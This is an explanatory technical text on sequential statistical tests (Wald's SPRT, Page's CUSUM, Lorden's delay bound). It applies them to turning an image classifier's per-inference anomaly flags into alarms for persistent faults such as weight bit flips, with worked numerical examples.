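# Sequential tests that turn per-inference flags into an alarm for a persistent fault

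## The problem: deciding from unreliable flags that something is lastingly wrong

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics concerned with deciding, after each new observation, whether the process producing the observations has changed. Its methods grew out of quality control in the 1940s and 1950s, when inspectors had to judge from a run of good and defective items whether a production line had gone wrong. Engineers now apply the same methods to machine-learning systems. Such a system makes a long series of inferences, each a single run of the model on one input, such as labelling one camera frame. A monitor can check each inference and flag signs of trouble, but it sometimes flags sound inferences and misses faulty ones. The operator therefore has to decide from many unreliable flags whether the system has a lasting fault.

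From here on, a *flag* is the yes/no mark that the check puts on a single inference, and an *alarm* is the decision, made from many flags, that a persistent fault is present.

### Flags, and the faults behind them

A per-inference check usually has no correct answer to compare the model's output with, so it measures something else, such as the contrast of the input, the size of the model's internal activations or the confidence of its output. It flags the inference if a measurement falls outside the system's normal range. The choice of range determines how often clean inferences are falsely flagged. The running example here is the monitor for a small image classifier in *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026), which gives eight such measurements a joint budget of 1% false flags. Each measurement gets an eighth of the budget, split equally between the two ends of its range, so the ranges run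 from the 0.0625th to the 99.9375th percentile of the values recorded on clean inferences.

Wider ranges would produce fewer false flags, but no width completely separates healthy from abnormal inferences. Some ordinary photographs are hard for the classifier, and its low confidence on them looks much like its low confidence on kinds of pictures it never saw in training. Ranges wide enough to pass all the hard photographs would also pass most of the unfamiliar pictures.

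Sateesan and Dushku measured three flag rates used below. On 8,000 clean test images, the check flagged 1.03%. They also flipped random bits in the model's stored weights. Among the corruptions that did substantial harm, the one with the lowest flag rate triggered flags on 66.5% of inferences and lowered the classifier's accuracy by 49.6 percentage points. On photographs of house numbers, which the classifier had never trained on, the check flagged 13.6%. The table shows what each rate amounts to for a camera that delivers 30 images a second.

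| State of the system | Flag rate | Expected flags in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1.03% | 3 |
| Weakest harmful weight corruption | 66.5% | 200 |
| Unfamiliar images | 13.6% | 41 |

The rate in the first row is the *healthy flag rate*, $p_0$. The rate while a given fault is present is the *fault flag rate*, $p_1$. At 30 inferences a second, a healthy system produces a flag about every 3 seconds, or about 26,700 a day, so a single flag cannot be used as the alarm.

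How much more the operator can do depends on how long the cause lasts. A transient anomaly, such as one odd picture or one doctored input, affects a single inference and leaves nothing behind. The check gets one chance at it. With a flag rate of 13.6% it misses a lone house-number picture about 86 times in 100, and no later calculation can make good the miss. A persistent fault stays: a flipped bit remains in memory until someone restores the weights or reloads the model, and a degraded sensor spoils the frames that follow as well. Every further inference is then another chance. During one second of house-number pictures the probability of at least one flag is about 99%, if the flags are independent. (For a healthy system it is 27%, which is why "at least one flag" is still a poor criterion.)

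However, a persistent fault may not trigger a flag on every inference. Even the weight corruption that halves the model's usefulness leaves a third of inferences unflagged, so one unflagged inference doesn't rule out a fault, and the evidence has to come from the rate of flags over many inferences.

### Why a repeated significance test fails

An ordinary significance test on the number of flags is sound if the sample is fixed in advance and tested once, but a monitor repeats the test. A healthy system should produce about 10 flags in 1,000 inferences, and it produces 17 or more only about 3% of the time, so 17 flags could count as significant at the 5% level. With a new block of 1,000 inferences to test every 33 seconds, the monitor runs 2,592 tests a day and raises between 80 and 90 false alarms on a healthy system.

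Pooling all the flags since start-up does not cure this. Write $S_n$ for the number of flags among the first $n$ inferences and standardise it:

$$Z_n = \frac{S_n - n p_0}{\sqrt{n p_0 (1-p_0)}}$$

On a healthy system, $Z_n$ exceeds 1.645 with a probability of about 5% for any large $n$ fixed beforehand. This figure does not apply to an operator who stops at the first $n$ where $Z_n$ exceeds 1.645, because the flags themselves then determine $n$. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the same problem in terms of p-values. At each fixed sample size, the p-value is below 5% with a probability of at most 5%, but for typical tests it falls below 5% at some point with a probability of 100%. The old name for this is "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

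The 5% risk becomes a certainty, even though the data overlap heavily, because looks that are far apart are nearly independent. The correlation between $Z_m$ and $Z_n$, for $m<n$, is $\sqrt{m/n}$, which is only 0.1 between the looks at 1,000 and 100,000 inferences, and 0.1 again between 100,000 and 10 million. Each hundredfold lengthening of the stream therefore adds a nearly independent 5% chance of a false alarm, and an endless stream adds infinitely many. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the peaks of $Z_n$ grow like $\sqrt{2 \ln \ln n}$, which eventually passes any fixed threshold.

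At everyday thresholds, testing after every observation soon produces many more false rejections than the nominal rate. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reproduced by simulation a table for yes/no data that Armitage, McPherson and Rowe had published in 1969. Testing at a nominal 5% gave about 17% false rejections by the 50th observation and 26% by the 150th. Testing at a nominal 1% gave more than 6% by the 150th. At strict thresholds, near-certain false rejection takes far longer because a double logarithm grows very slowly, and the statistician I. J. Good thought the whole objection theoretical for that reason. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) quotes his estimate that being reasonably sure of getting a three-standard-deviation result would take billions of years of sampling.

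Cautious users also get too many false positives. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, simulated people who watch a running experiment and stop only when the result is significant and the sample is large enough according to a sample-size calculator. By 10,000 observations, their false-positive rate was more than double the nominal rate. In a simulation in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), the results are first checked at 100 respondents and then only after every tenth respondent, and the false-positive rate is still severely inflated.

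Clinical statisticians found a way to correct for repeated looks at the data when the number of looks is known in advance. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article* recounts McPherson's example, in which ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and a stricter threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. This correction doesn't work for a monitor that runs until someone switches it off, because the number of looks isn't known in advance.

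The pooled test also takes longer to detect a fault the longer it has been running, a problem that clinical trials mostly don't have. After one healthy day, the threshold of 1.645 is about 267 flags above the expected count. If the count is at its expected value when the 66.5% fault begins, it takes about 410 inferences, or 14 seconds, to reach the threshold. After a hundred healthy days, the same fault takes ten times as long to detect.

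### Evidence, stopping and delay

A better currency than the raw count is the *log-likelihood ratio*: the logarithm of how much more probable the flags are at rate $p_1$ than at rate $p_0$. For the weight corruption, one flagged inference contributes

$$\ln\frac{0.665}{0.0103} = 4.168,$$

and one unflagged inference contributes

$$\ln\frac{1-0.665}{1-0.0103} = \ln\frac{0.335}{0.9897} = -1.083.$$

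The unit is the nat, since the logarithm is natural. If the flags are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the logarithms add. For three inferences that come out as flag, no flag, flag, the sum is $4.168 - 1.083 + 4.168 \approx 7.25$. This pattern is therefore $e^{7.25} \approx 1{,}400$ times as probable under the fault as on a healthy system. Four unflagged inferences slightly more than cancel one flag.

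The amounts depend on which fault the operator is testing for. For unfamiliar images, with $p_1 = 0.136$, a flag adds only 2.58 nats and an unflagged inference subtracts 0.136, so it takes 19 unflagged inferences to cancel a flag. The ratio updates the odds of a fault and does not itself give the fault's probability. An operator who put the odds of the weight corruption at one in a million before the flag should put them at about one in 15,500 after it. Adding the amounts also assumes that inferences are independent, which successive frames of the same scene may well not be. If flags cluster for harmless reasons, the sum overstates the evidence.

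A rule raises its alarm at some inference $T$, with $T=\infty$ if it never does. $T$ must be a *stopping time*, meaning that the flags up to any inference $t$ determine whether the alarm has sounded by $t$. The inference that brings the tenth flag is a stopping time, but the last flag before a quiet hour is not, because nobody can identify it until the hour is over.

If the fault begins just after inference $\nu$ and the alarm comes at $T > \nu$, the *detection delay* is $T-\nu$ inferences. An alarm on the first affected inference has a delay of 1, and a delay of 12 means 0.4 seconds in the running example. An alarm before the fault is false and has no delay, so it is natural to average only over cases where the rule had not raised an alarm by the time the fault began. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) calls this the conditional average detection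 delay. It can depend on when the fault starts and on the flags just before it. Lorden's 1971 criterion, described in *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (2025), takes the worst case over both.

### Four meanings of "bounded false alarms"

A rule can achieve a short delay by alarming on very little evidence, so a delay figure means little without a false-alarm figure. A promise that false alarms are "bounded" can mean any of four things. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) shows how much these meanings can differ by using a deliberately crude rule made up of independent tests, each of which signals with probability $1/\gamma$. Suppose one test runs at every inference and $\gamma$ is 2,592,000, the number of inferences in a day. $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ and $\mathbb{E}_\infty$ denote probability and expectation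 for a system that stays healthy forever.

| Measure | Definition | Value for this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Per-window probability | Probability that one given window of healthy inferences satisfies the rule | 0.00004% (the window is a single inference) |
| Horizon false-alarm probability | $\mathbb{P}_\infty(T \le H)$ | 4% for an hour, 63% for a day |
| Lifetime false-alarm probability | $\mathbb{P}_\infty(T < \infty)$ | 100% |
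| Mean time to false alarm | $\mathbb{E}_\infty[T]$ | One day |

To work out how often false alarms will occur, an operator needs to know both the false-alarm probability per window and the number of windows. Sateesan and Dushku's prototype alarms when at least two of the last three inferences carry flags, with an estimated false-alarm probability of $3.2\times10^{-4}$ per three-inference window. Since 30 windows end every second, a healthy system produces a window that meets this condition about every 105 seconds on average. Separate alarms are somewhat rarer, because one pair of flags can satisfy two overlapping windows. Sateesan and Dushku warn that false alarms accumulate and that choosing a rule requires an explicit time horizon.

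A horizon probability is the chance of a false alarm during a period of known length, such as a shift, a flight or a mission. It matters when that period starts. Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, want the bound on this probability to hold over any stretch of, say, 30 days, whenever it begins. They monitor psychiatric patients through smartphone data, where false alarms cause needless follow-up and alert fatigue. In their simulations, daily tests at an unadjusted 5% level pushed the false-alarm probability over 14-day stretches far above the target. Dividing the permitted error by the number of days tended to make the tests too strict and miss more real changes, because it ignores the strong correlation between tests on overlapping data. Martin and colleagues instead set the threshold by simulating healthy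 data.

For a fleet owner, the lifetime probability of a false alarm is the share of healthy devices that will ever raise an alarm, however long they run. It is the strictest of the measures that follow a rule through time. Song points out that a rule that keeps this probability below 1 has some chance of never raising an alarm on a healthy system, so its mean time to false alarm is infinite, and that the same bound applies to the probability of a false alarm within any time horizon. Meeting this requirement often lengthens the detection delay.

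The mean time to false alarm, which statisticians call the in-control average run length, lets an operator estimate how many needless call-outs to expect over the years, provided the monitor restarts after each one. But it only loosely limits the chance of a false alarm on any particular day. For example, a rule that sounds the alarm immediately half the time and otherwise waits for $2\gamma$ inferences also has a mean of about $\gamma$, and nobody would want it. In 1998, Lai addressed this weakness by bounding the probability of a false alarm within any $m$ successive observations. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) notes that, for a suitable $m$, this condition is stronger than a minimum mean time to false alarm.

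## 1943 to 1948: Wald's test between two flag rates

The log-likelihood ratio turns a stream of flags into a running total of evidence, but an operator also needs to know when the total is large enough to act on. In 1943, Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, worked out an answer for a problem about ammunition.

### From test firings to a stopping rule

Factory inspectors already used a simple form of sequential testing called double sampling, in which they drew a second sample only if the first was inconclusive. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, Walter Bartky extended this to many stages in 1943, while Wald was developing his more general theory.

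Wald's theory came out of weapons testing. *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (Conversable Economist, 2020) retells the account of W. Allen Wallis, director of research at the Statistical Research Group, a wartime team at Columbia. A trial of new ordnance could take thousands of rounds. An officer told Wallis that an experienced observer could sometimes see within a few hundred rounds that the new type was far better or far worse than hoped, and asked for a mechanical rule for stopping early. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman saw that a test slightly inefficient at its full sample size could still need fewer rounds on average, because it would often end early. Wallis doubted that the two of them could manage the mathematics, so they took the problem to Wald, who was unenthusiastic. The next day Wald telephoned to say that such tests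 might exist but would probably be less powerful than the existing ones. A day later he called again to say that the tests did exist and were more powerful, and that he could explain how to construct them.

Wald set out the theory in a restricted report of September 1943 and published it in 1945 in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. After each observation, the experimenter accepts the hypothesis, rejects it or makes another observation.

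For flags, the two hypotheses are that every inference so far had flag probability $p_0$, or that every inference so far had flag probability $p_1$. With $S_n$ flags among the first $n$ inferences, the log-likelihood ratio is

$$L_n = S_n \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (n-S_n)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}.$$

For the weakest harmful weight corruption in the running example, each flag adds 4.17 to $L_n$ and each unflagged inference subtracts 1.08. Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT) compares $L_n$ with a lower boundary $\ln A$ and an upper boundary $\ln B$. The operator raises the alarm when $L_n$ reaches $\ln B$, declares the system healthy when it reaches $\ln A$, and otherwise waits for the next inference.

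### Boundaries from error rates

Suppose the operator will accept a probability $\alpha$ of a false alarm on a healthy system and a probability $\beta$ of declaring a faulty system healthy. Wald avoided having to calculate the distribution of $L_n$ when the test stops, which is hard but would seem necessary for meeting these limits.

Take one sequence that ends in an alarm, say two flags in a row. Its log-likelihood ratio is 8.34, so it is about 4,170 times as probable under the fault as on a healthy system. Every other sequence that ends at the upper boundary is likewise at least $B$ times as probable under the fault. Now add up the probabilities of all these sequences. Under the fault they total $1-\beta'$, where $\beta'$ is the true probability of missing the fault, and on a healthy system they total the true false-alarm probability $\alpha'$. The same argument works at the lower boundary,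 where every sequence is at most $A$ times as probable under the fault. The results are

$$\alpha' \le \frac{1-\beta'}{B} \le \frac{1}{B}, \qquad \beta' \le A(1-\alpha') \le A.$$

Statisticians call this step a change of measure, because it obtains a probability under one hypothesis from probabilities under the other. The inequalities are exact, provided the test eventually ends. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves that it does by showing that the chance it is still running after $n$ observations shrinks at least geometrically with $n$.

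The approximation comes in when the operator turns the inequalities round to choose $A$ and $B$. If $L_n$ always landed exactly on a boundary, the first inequality on each side would be an equality, and solving the pair would give

$$B = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad A = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.01$, these are 990 and 0.01001, and the boundaries for $L_n$ are 6.90 and −4.60. The sum usually jumps past a boundary by an amount called the *overshoot*, so Wald's formulas guarantee only that the true error rates satisfy $\alpha' \le \alpha/(1-\beta)$, $\beta' \le \beta/(1-\alpha)$ and $\alpha'+\beta' \le \alpha+\beta$. One of the two can therefore exceed its target, but not both. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) note in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that people still use these boundaries very often, and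 that two R packages apply them. An operator who wants both guarantees can set $B = 1/\alpha$ and $A = \beta$ instead. With error targets this small, that only moves the upper boundary from 6.898 to 6.908.

### How many inferences the test needs

The expected length of the test follows from a second result of Wald's. Let $N$ be the inference at which the test stops, and let $\mu$ be the average amount that one inference adds to the sum. *Wald's identity* is

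$$\mathbb{E}[L_N] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[N].$$

This needs a proof because $N$ is not fixed in advance. The flags determine it, and the inferences just before an alarm contain more flags than usual. $L_N$ is the sum of the contributions of inferences 1, 2, 3 and so on, where inference $j$ counts only if the test is still running when it arrives. Whether the test is still running depends only on the first $j-1$ inferences, so it is independent of what inference $j$ adds. The expected contribution of inference $j$ is therefore $\mu$ times the probability that $N \ge j$, and these probabilities add up to $\mathbb{E}[N]$. The proof requires the inferences to be independent with a common distribution, and $\mathbb{E}[N]$ to be finite, which the geometric bound guarantees.

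During the weight corruption, the average step is

$$\mu_1 = 0.665 \times 4.168 - 0.335 \times 1.083 = 2.409 \text{ nats}.$$

This is the *information per inference*, which statisticians also know as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. On a healthy system the average step is

$$\mu_0 = 0.0103 \times 4.168 - 0.9897 \times 1.083 = -1.029 \text{ nats}.$$

If there were no overshoot, $L_N$ would equal one of the two boundaries, with known probabilities. Dividing its expected value by the average step gives

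$$\mathbb{E}_1[N] \approx \frac{0.99 \times 6.898 - 0.01 \times 4.604}{2.409} \approx 2.8$$

inferences under the fault, and

$$\mathbb{E}_0[N] \approx \frac{0.001 \times 6.898 - 0.999 \times 4.604}{-1.029} \approx 4.5$$

on a healthy system. A test for the weaker evidence from unfamiliar images, with $p_1 = 0.136$ and the same error targets, needs about 29 and 43 inferences by the same formulas. That is still about a second of video.

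These formulas are exact in some cases. The MIT notes describe one in which each observation multiplies the likelihood ratio by either $t$ or $1/t$, and the boundaries are whole powers of $t$. Flag rates of 1/3 and 2/3 give $t=2$. Suppose the operator raises the alarm once flags outnumber unflagged inferences by five, and declares the system healthy once flags trail by five. Each error probability is then exactly 1/33, or about 3%, and the test takes 14.1 inferences on average. A fixed-sample test needs 23 inferences to keep both error probabilities within 5%.

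The running example is far from this ideal, because one flag covers 60% of the distance from zero to the upper boundary. The figures of 2.8 and 4.5 are both too low. Four unflagged inferences bring the sum to −4.33, just short of the lower boundary, and the fifth takes it to −5.42, so a healthy verdict takes at least five inferences and the average cannot be 4.5. Under the fault, two flags in a row carry the sum 1.44 nats past the upper boundary, and the average overshoot across all alarms is about 1.4 nats. At 2.409 nats per inference, this overshoot accounts for the 0.6 of an inference missing from the 2.8 figure.

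Since an inference has only two possible outcomes, one can list the sequences that end the test and add up their probabilities:

| | Target, or value without overshoot | True value |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm probability | 0.1% | 0.036% |
| Probability of missing the fault | 1% | 0.44% |
| Expected inferences under the fault | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Expected inferences when healthy | 4.5 | 5.3 |

The test is therefore slower and more accurate than the formulas predict. In 74% of faulty runs, a second flag within the first three inferences triggers the alarm, which is also the condition in Sateesan and Dushku's two-of-three rule. The MIT notes also give a limit on how far the error rate can fall below its bound. One inference multiplies the ratio by at most 64.6, so the ratio at the alarm is less than $64.6B$, and $\alpha'$ is at least 0.0016%.

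Fischer and Ramdas found a way to use the unused error probability to make the test faster. Their method is easiest to follow in the version of the test with no lower boundary and an upper boundary of $B = 1{,}000$. On a healthy system, each inference multiplies the likelihood ratio by a factor whose expected value is exactly 1, but the false-alarm guarantee requires only that this expected value not exceed 1. After a first flag the ratio is 64.6. A second flag would take it to about 4,170, although 1,000 is enough for an alarm. Fischer and Ramdas cap the ratio at 1,000, which lowers the expected factor below 1. They then scale up the factors for a flag and for no flag, with the cap still in place, until the expected factor is 1 again.

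With the scaling, an unflagged inference right after the first flag in the running example lowers the running total by 0.16 nats instead of 1.08. The sequence flag, no flag, no flag, flag now raises an alarm, which it would not do in the ordinary test, and the false-alarm probability is still at most 0.1%. The modified test never stops later than the original. To compute the scaling, the operator has to know how the flags behave on a healthy system, which here means knowing $p_0$.

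### The optimality theorem

Wald conjectured early on that no other test could do better on average than the SPRT, and Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved it in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. Any test whose two error probabilities are no larger than those of a given SPRT needs at least as many observations on average as that SPRT under each hypothesis. The MIT notes call this unexpectedly strong, since one might have thought that letting a test run longer on healthy systems could make it faster on faulty ones.

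The saving depends on the example. For the weight corruption, the smallest fixed sample that meets both error targets is nine inferences, with an alarm at three or more flags. The SPRT takes an average of 3.4 inferences under the fault and 5.3 without it. The theorem does not limit the length of a single run, and about 5% of healthy runs and 1.5% of faulty ones take longer than nine inferences.

The proof assigns a loss to each inference and to each kind of wrong verdict, and a prior probability to the fault. To minimize the expected total loss, the operator should continue while the updated probability of a fault lies between two thresholds and stop once it leaves that interval. That probability rises and falls with the likelihood ratio, so this rule is an SPRT. Wald and Wolfowitz also needed the converse, that for any SPRT and any prior probability, some choice of losses makes that SPRT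 minimize the expected total loss. A rival test whose error probabilities are no larger has no greater expected loss from wrong verdicts. Its expected total loss cannot be lower than the SPRT's, so it cannot use fewer inferences on average over the two hypotheses, weighted by the prior. Since this holds for every prior, including those very close to 0 or 1, the rival cannot need fewer inferences on average under either hypothesis.

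In *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Skibinsky (1963) described and repaired gaps in the original argument. One was circular reasoning. Wald and Wolfowitz used the low expected loss of their candidate rule to show that it was an SPRT, but a rigorous proof of the low expected loss must first show that the rule always ends, and the natural way to show that is to use the fact that it is an SPRT.

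The other gap was an unstated assumption that the test has some chance of accepting the first hypothesis when the second is true. For flags, this excludes a fault that triggers a flag on every inference. Sateesan and Dushku found such faults in an 8-bit version of the classifier, where all five harmful corruptions they found were flagged every time. With $p_1 = 1$, an unflagged inference contributes $\ln 0$, or minus infinity, but such a fault never produces one, so the test can never accept the healthy hypothesis when the fault is present. Skibinsky's proof covers this case too. Setting $p_1 = 1$ is still risky, because if the true rate is 99.9%, a single unflagged inference permanently rules out the fault.

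Even with its proof repaired, the theorem applies only when the observations are independent and all follow the same one of two distributions, both of which the operator has specified completely. It also compares tests by their true error probabilities. In the example, an SPRT with Wald's approximate boundaries has true error probabilities of 0.036% and 0.44%, and no test at least that accurate is faster on average. A test that used the full 0.1% and 1% allowed might be faster.

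The requirement of two fully specified distributions matters most for a monitor, because an operator seldom knows the fault flag rate in advance. Suppose the test is set up for the weight corruption and the camera instead delivers unfamiliar images from the start, with a flag rate of 13.6%. The sum then changes by

$$0.136 \times 4.168 - 0.864 \times 1.083 = -0.37$$

nats per inference on average. The flag rate is 13 times the healthy one, and yet the sum drifts towards the verdict "healthy", which is how the test ends about 85% of the time. The 0.44% chance of a miss applies to the fault that the operator had in mind and not to faults in general.

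### Why the test fails as a standing monitor

A monitor has to keep watching a system that is probably healthy now and may become faulty later. Removing the lower boundary adapts the test to this task, because the test can then end only in an alarm. The change-of-measure argument still gives $\alpha' \le 1/B$ for a healthy system that runs forever, which is a special case of Ville's inequality. With $B = 1{,}000$, the probability that a healthy device ever raises an alarm is at most one in a thousand. The true figure in the running example is again about 0.036%. If the fault is present from the first inference, the test is certain to detect it eventually, and Fischer and Ramdas cite a proof that it does so in the smallest expected number of inferences for its false-alarm probability.

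If the fault starts later, the delay can be much longer. On a healthy system the sum falls by 1.03 nats per inference, without limit. After 10,000 healthy inferences, less than six minutes of video, it is near −10,290. Once the weights are corrupted, the sum has to rise by about 10,300 nats before the test raises an alarm. At 2.409 nats per inference, that takes about 4,300 inferences, or nearly two and a half minutes. The test would have caught the same fault in a tenth of a second at start-up.

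The delay is about 43% of the preceding healthy period, which is more than ten hours after one healthy day. Even the pooled significance test needed only 14 seconds after the same day, because its threshold recedes with the square root of the running time, while the deficit here grows in proportion to the running time.

The arithmetic is correct. The sum compares the hypothesis that the system has been healthy for the whole record with the hypothesis that it has been faulty for the whole record. After 10,000 healthy inferences, the second hypothesis is extremely implausible, and a few hundred inferences with many flags barely change that. In fact the system was healthy at first and faulty later, which neither hypothesis allows. The optimality theorem doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes a single distribution throughout.

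Keeping the lower boundary prevents the deficit from building up, but reaching that boundary ends the test. In 95% of healthy runs, the test stops with a healthy verdict after five unflagged inferences, a sixth of a second after start-up. If a bit flips in the classifier's memory a minute later, no test is running to detect it. The operator could start a new test after each healthy verdict, and E. S. Page based his cumulative sum on this kind of restart in 1954.

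## 1954 to 1986: Page's cumulative sum and the limits on detection speed

Page, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, restarted Wald's test immediately after every healthy verdict. He also set the lower boundary at zero, so a test ends as soon as the evidence gathered since its start is no longer positive. The result is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM.

### The recursion and a worked trace

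Let $z_n$ be the log-likelihood ratio of inference $n$, which for the weight corruption is 4.17 if the inference carries a flag and −1.08 if it does not. Starting from $C_0 = 0$, the monitor computes

$$C_n = \max(0,\; C_{n-1} + z_n)$$

and raises the alarm at the first inference where $C_n$ reaches a threshold $h$. The table follows twelve inferences with a threshold of 13.8. The third column holds Wald's unrestarted sum $L_n$ for comparison.

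| Inference | Flag | $L_n$ | $C_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | −1.08 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 3.08 | 4.17 |
| 3 | no | 2.00 | 3.08 |
| 4 | no | 0.92 | 2.00 |
| 5 | no | −0.17 | 0.92 |
| 6 | no | −1.25 | 0 |
| 7 | no | −2.33 | 0 |
| 8 | yes | 1.84 | 4.17 |
| 9 | yes | 6.00 | 8.34 |
| 10 | no | 4.92 | 7.25 |
| 11 | yes | 9.09 | 11.42 |
| 12 | yes | 13.26 | 15.59 (alarm) |

The flag at inference 2 raises the CUSUM to 4.17. The next four inferences are unflagged and lower the sum. The last of them would take it to −0.17, so it resets to zero. Four flags in the next burst of five inferences then raise it above the threshold. In terms of Wald's test, the monitor has run four tests in a row. The first three covered inference 1, inferences 2 to 6, and inference 7, and each ended in a healthy verdict. The fourth began at inference 8 and ended in the alarm.

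The same number has another meaning, which explains why zero is a sensible place to restart. If the operator knew that a fault had begun at inference $k$, the evidence for it would be the sum of $z_k, z_{k+1}, \dots, z_n$. The operator doesn't know $k$, so a natural substitute is the largest such sum over all possible starting points:

$$C_n = \max_{1 \le k \le n+1} \sum_{i=k}^{n} z_i,$$

where $k=n+1$ stands for "no fault yet" and gives an empty sum, equal to zero. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, show in one step that this maximum obeys Page's recursion. A new inference adds the same $z_n$ to the sum for every earlier starting point, so the leader stays the leader and its sum becomes $C_{n-1}+z_n$. The only new candidate is the empty sum. The monitor therefore searches every possible start time, however long it has been running, while storing one number.

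The starting point that gives the maximum is also an estimate of when the fault began. At the alarm in the table, that point is inference 8, and the four flags and one unflagged inference from there on add up to 15.59. *Change Detection Algorithms*, a textbook chapter that derives the CUSUM in four ways, describes it as a sum over a sliding window whose length depends on the data. Here the window is five inferences long.

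Another form of the rule relates the two sums in the table. The CUSUM equals the height of $L_n$ above its lowest point so far, including its starting value of zero. At inference 12 that is $13.26 + 2.33 = 15.59$. Because the CUSUM is measured from this lowest point, a long healthy record does not delay detection of a later fault.

### Page's formula for the mean time to false alarm

Because the CUSUM is a chain of identical tests, its mean time to false alarm follows from the behaviour of one of them. Let $N$ be the length of one test on a healthy system, and let $q$ be the probability that it ends at the upper boundary. Each test begins from zero and uses new inferences, so the tests are independent. The number of tests up to and including the one that triggers the alarm then has a geometric distribution with mean $1/q$. By Wald's identity, the expected total length is the expected length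 of one test multiplied by the expected number of tests:

$$\mathbb{E}_\infty[T] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_0[N]}{q}.$$

This is Page's formula. The same reasoning gives the mean detection delay when the fault is present from the first inference, using the length and upper-exit probability of a test under the fault.

A guaranteed minimum takes only two further observations. Every test lasts at least one inference, so $\mathbb{E}_0[N] \ge 1$. And Wald's change-of-measure argument applies to each test, so the probability of reaching $h$ on a healthy system is at most $e^{-h}$. Therefore

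$$\mathbb{E}_\infty[T] \ge e^{h}.$$

Setting $h = \ln\gamma$ guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least $\gamma$ inferences. For a million inferences, a little over nine hours of video, $h$ is 13.8, the value used in the table. The guarantee does not depend on the fault flag rate, provided the operator computes the evidence with the correct healthy rate.

It is also conservative. In the running example, a test on a healthy system lasts 1.04 inferences on average, because it nearly always ends with its first unflagged inference. Summing the probabilities of the flag sequences that reach 13.8 gives $q \approx 1.28 \times 10^{-7}$. Page's formula gives a mean time to false alarm of about 8.2 million inferences, or just over three days. Most of the difference comes from overshoot, since the CUSUM moves in jumps of 4.17 and usually lands well above the threshold. With the fault present,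 a test lasts 4.18 inferences on average and ends in an alarm 66% of the time, so the mean delay is about 6.4 inferences.

### Lorden's limit on detection delay

Page's rule was simple and evidently fast, but nobody had shown how much faster another rule might be. Gary Lorden, a mathematician at the California Institute of Technology, answered that question for the case where the time between false alarms is long, in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971). According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, much of his early work on change detection came out of collaborations with researchers at the nearby Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

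Lorden judged a rule by its worst-case delay over all possible start times of the fault and all patterns of flags before it. For the CUSUM, the expected delay is longest when the sum is zero as the fault begins, because a sum above zero is already closer to the alarm threshold.

To bound that delay from above, Lorden pictured the CUSUM as a set of parallel tests without lower boundaries, one of which starts at every inference. The CUSUM raises its alarm as soon as any one of them reaches $h$. One of these tests starts exactly when the fault does, and the CUSUM cannot be later than that test. Write $I$ for the information per inference. By Wald's identity, the test that starts with the fault needs on average $h/I$ inferences plus a little for the overshoot. With $h = \ln\gamma$, the worst-case delay is therefore at most

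$$\frac{\ln\gamma + \text{mean overshoot}}{I}.$$

The harder half of the result is that no other rule can do much better. A short argument, different in detail from Lorden's, shows why. Take any rule with a mean time to false alarm of at least $\gamma$, and cut a healthy stream into blocks of $m$ inferences. If, in every block it entered, the rule had a chance of more than $m/\gamma$ of raising an alarm, it would enter fewer than $\gamma/m$ blocks on average, and its mean time to false alarm would be less than $\gamma$. So in at least one block, the rule has a chance of at most $m/\gamma$ of raising an alarm, given that it has stayed silent until then. Suppose the fault begins at the start of that block.

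The rule sees only flags, and the fault changes nothing except how probable each pattern of flags is. A pattern that carries $x$ nats of evidence is $e^x$ times as probable under the fault as on a healthy system. During the fault, $m$ inferences carry about $mI$ nats, so the chance of an alarm within the block is at most about

$$\frac{m}{\gamma}\,e^{mI}.$$

This remains small as long as $mI$ is clearly less than $\ln\gamma$. The alarm must therefore usually take about $\ln\gamma / I$ inferences or more, and for any rule with that mean time to false alarm,

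$$\text{worst-case delay} \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \gamma}{I}\,(1+o(1)),$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a term that vanishes as $\gamma$ grows. The upper bound for the CUSUM has the same leading term, so no rule can be faster by more than a vanishing fraction.

If the mean time to a false alarm is a million inferences, the limit for the weight corruption, at 2.41 nats per inference, is $13.8/2.41$, or roughly 6 inferences. For the unfamiliar images, at 0.234 nats per inference, it is roughly 59 inferences, or two seconds of video. Each figure assumes a CUSUM set up for that fault. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the mean time to a false alarm, so making that time a thousand times longer adds 6.9 nats to the threshold, or about 3 more inferences for the corruption and 30 for the unfamiliar images. A better per-inference check helps much more, because doubling the information per inference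 halves the delay.

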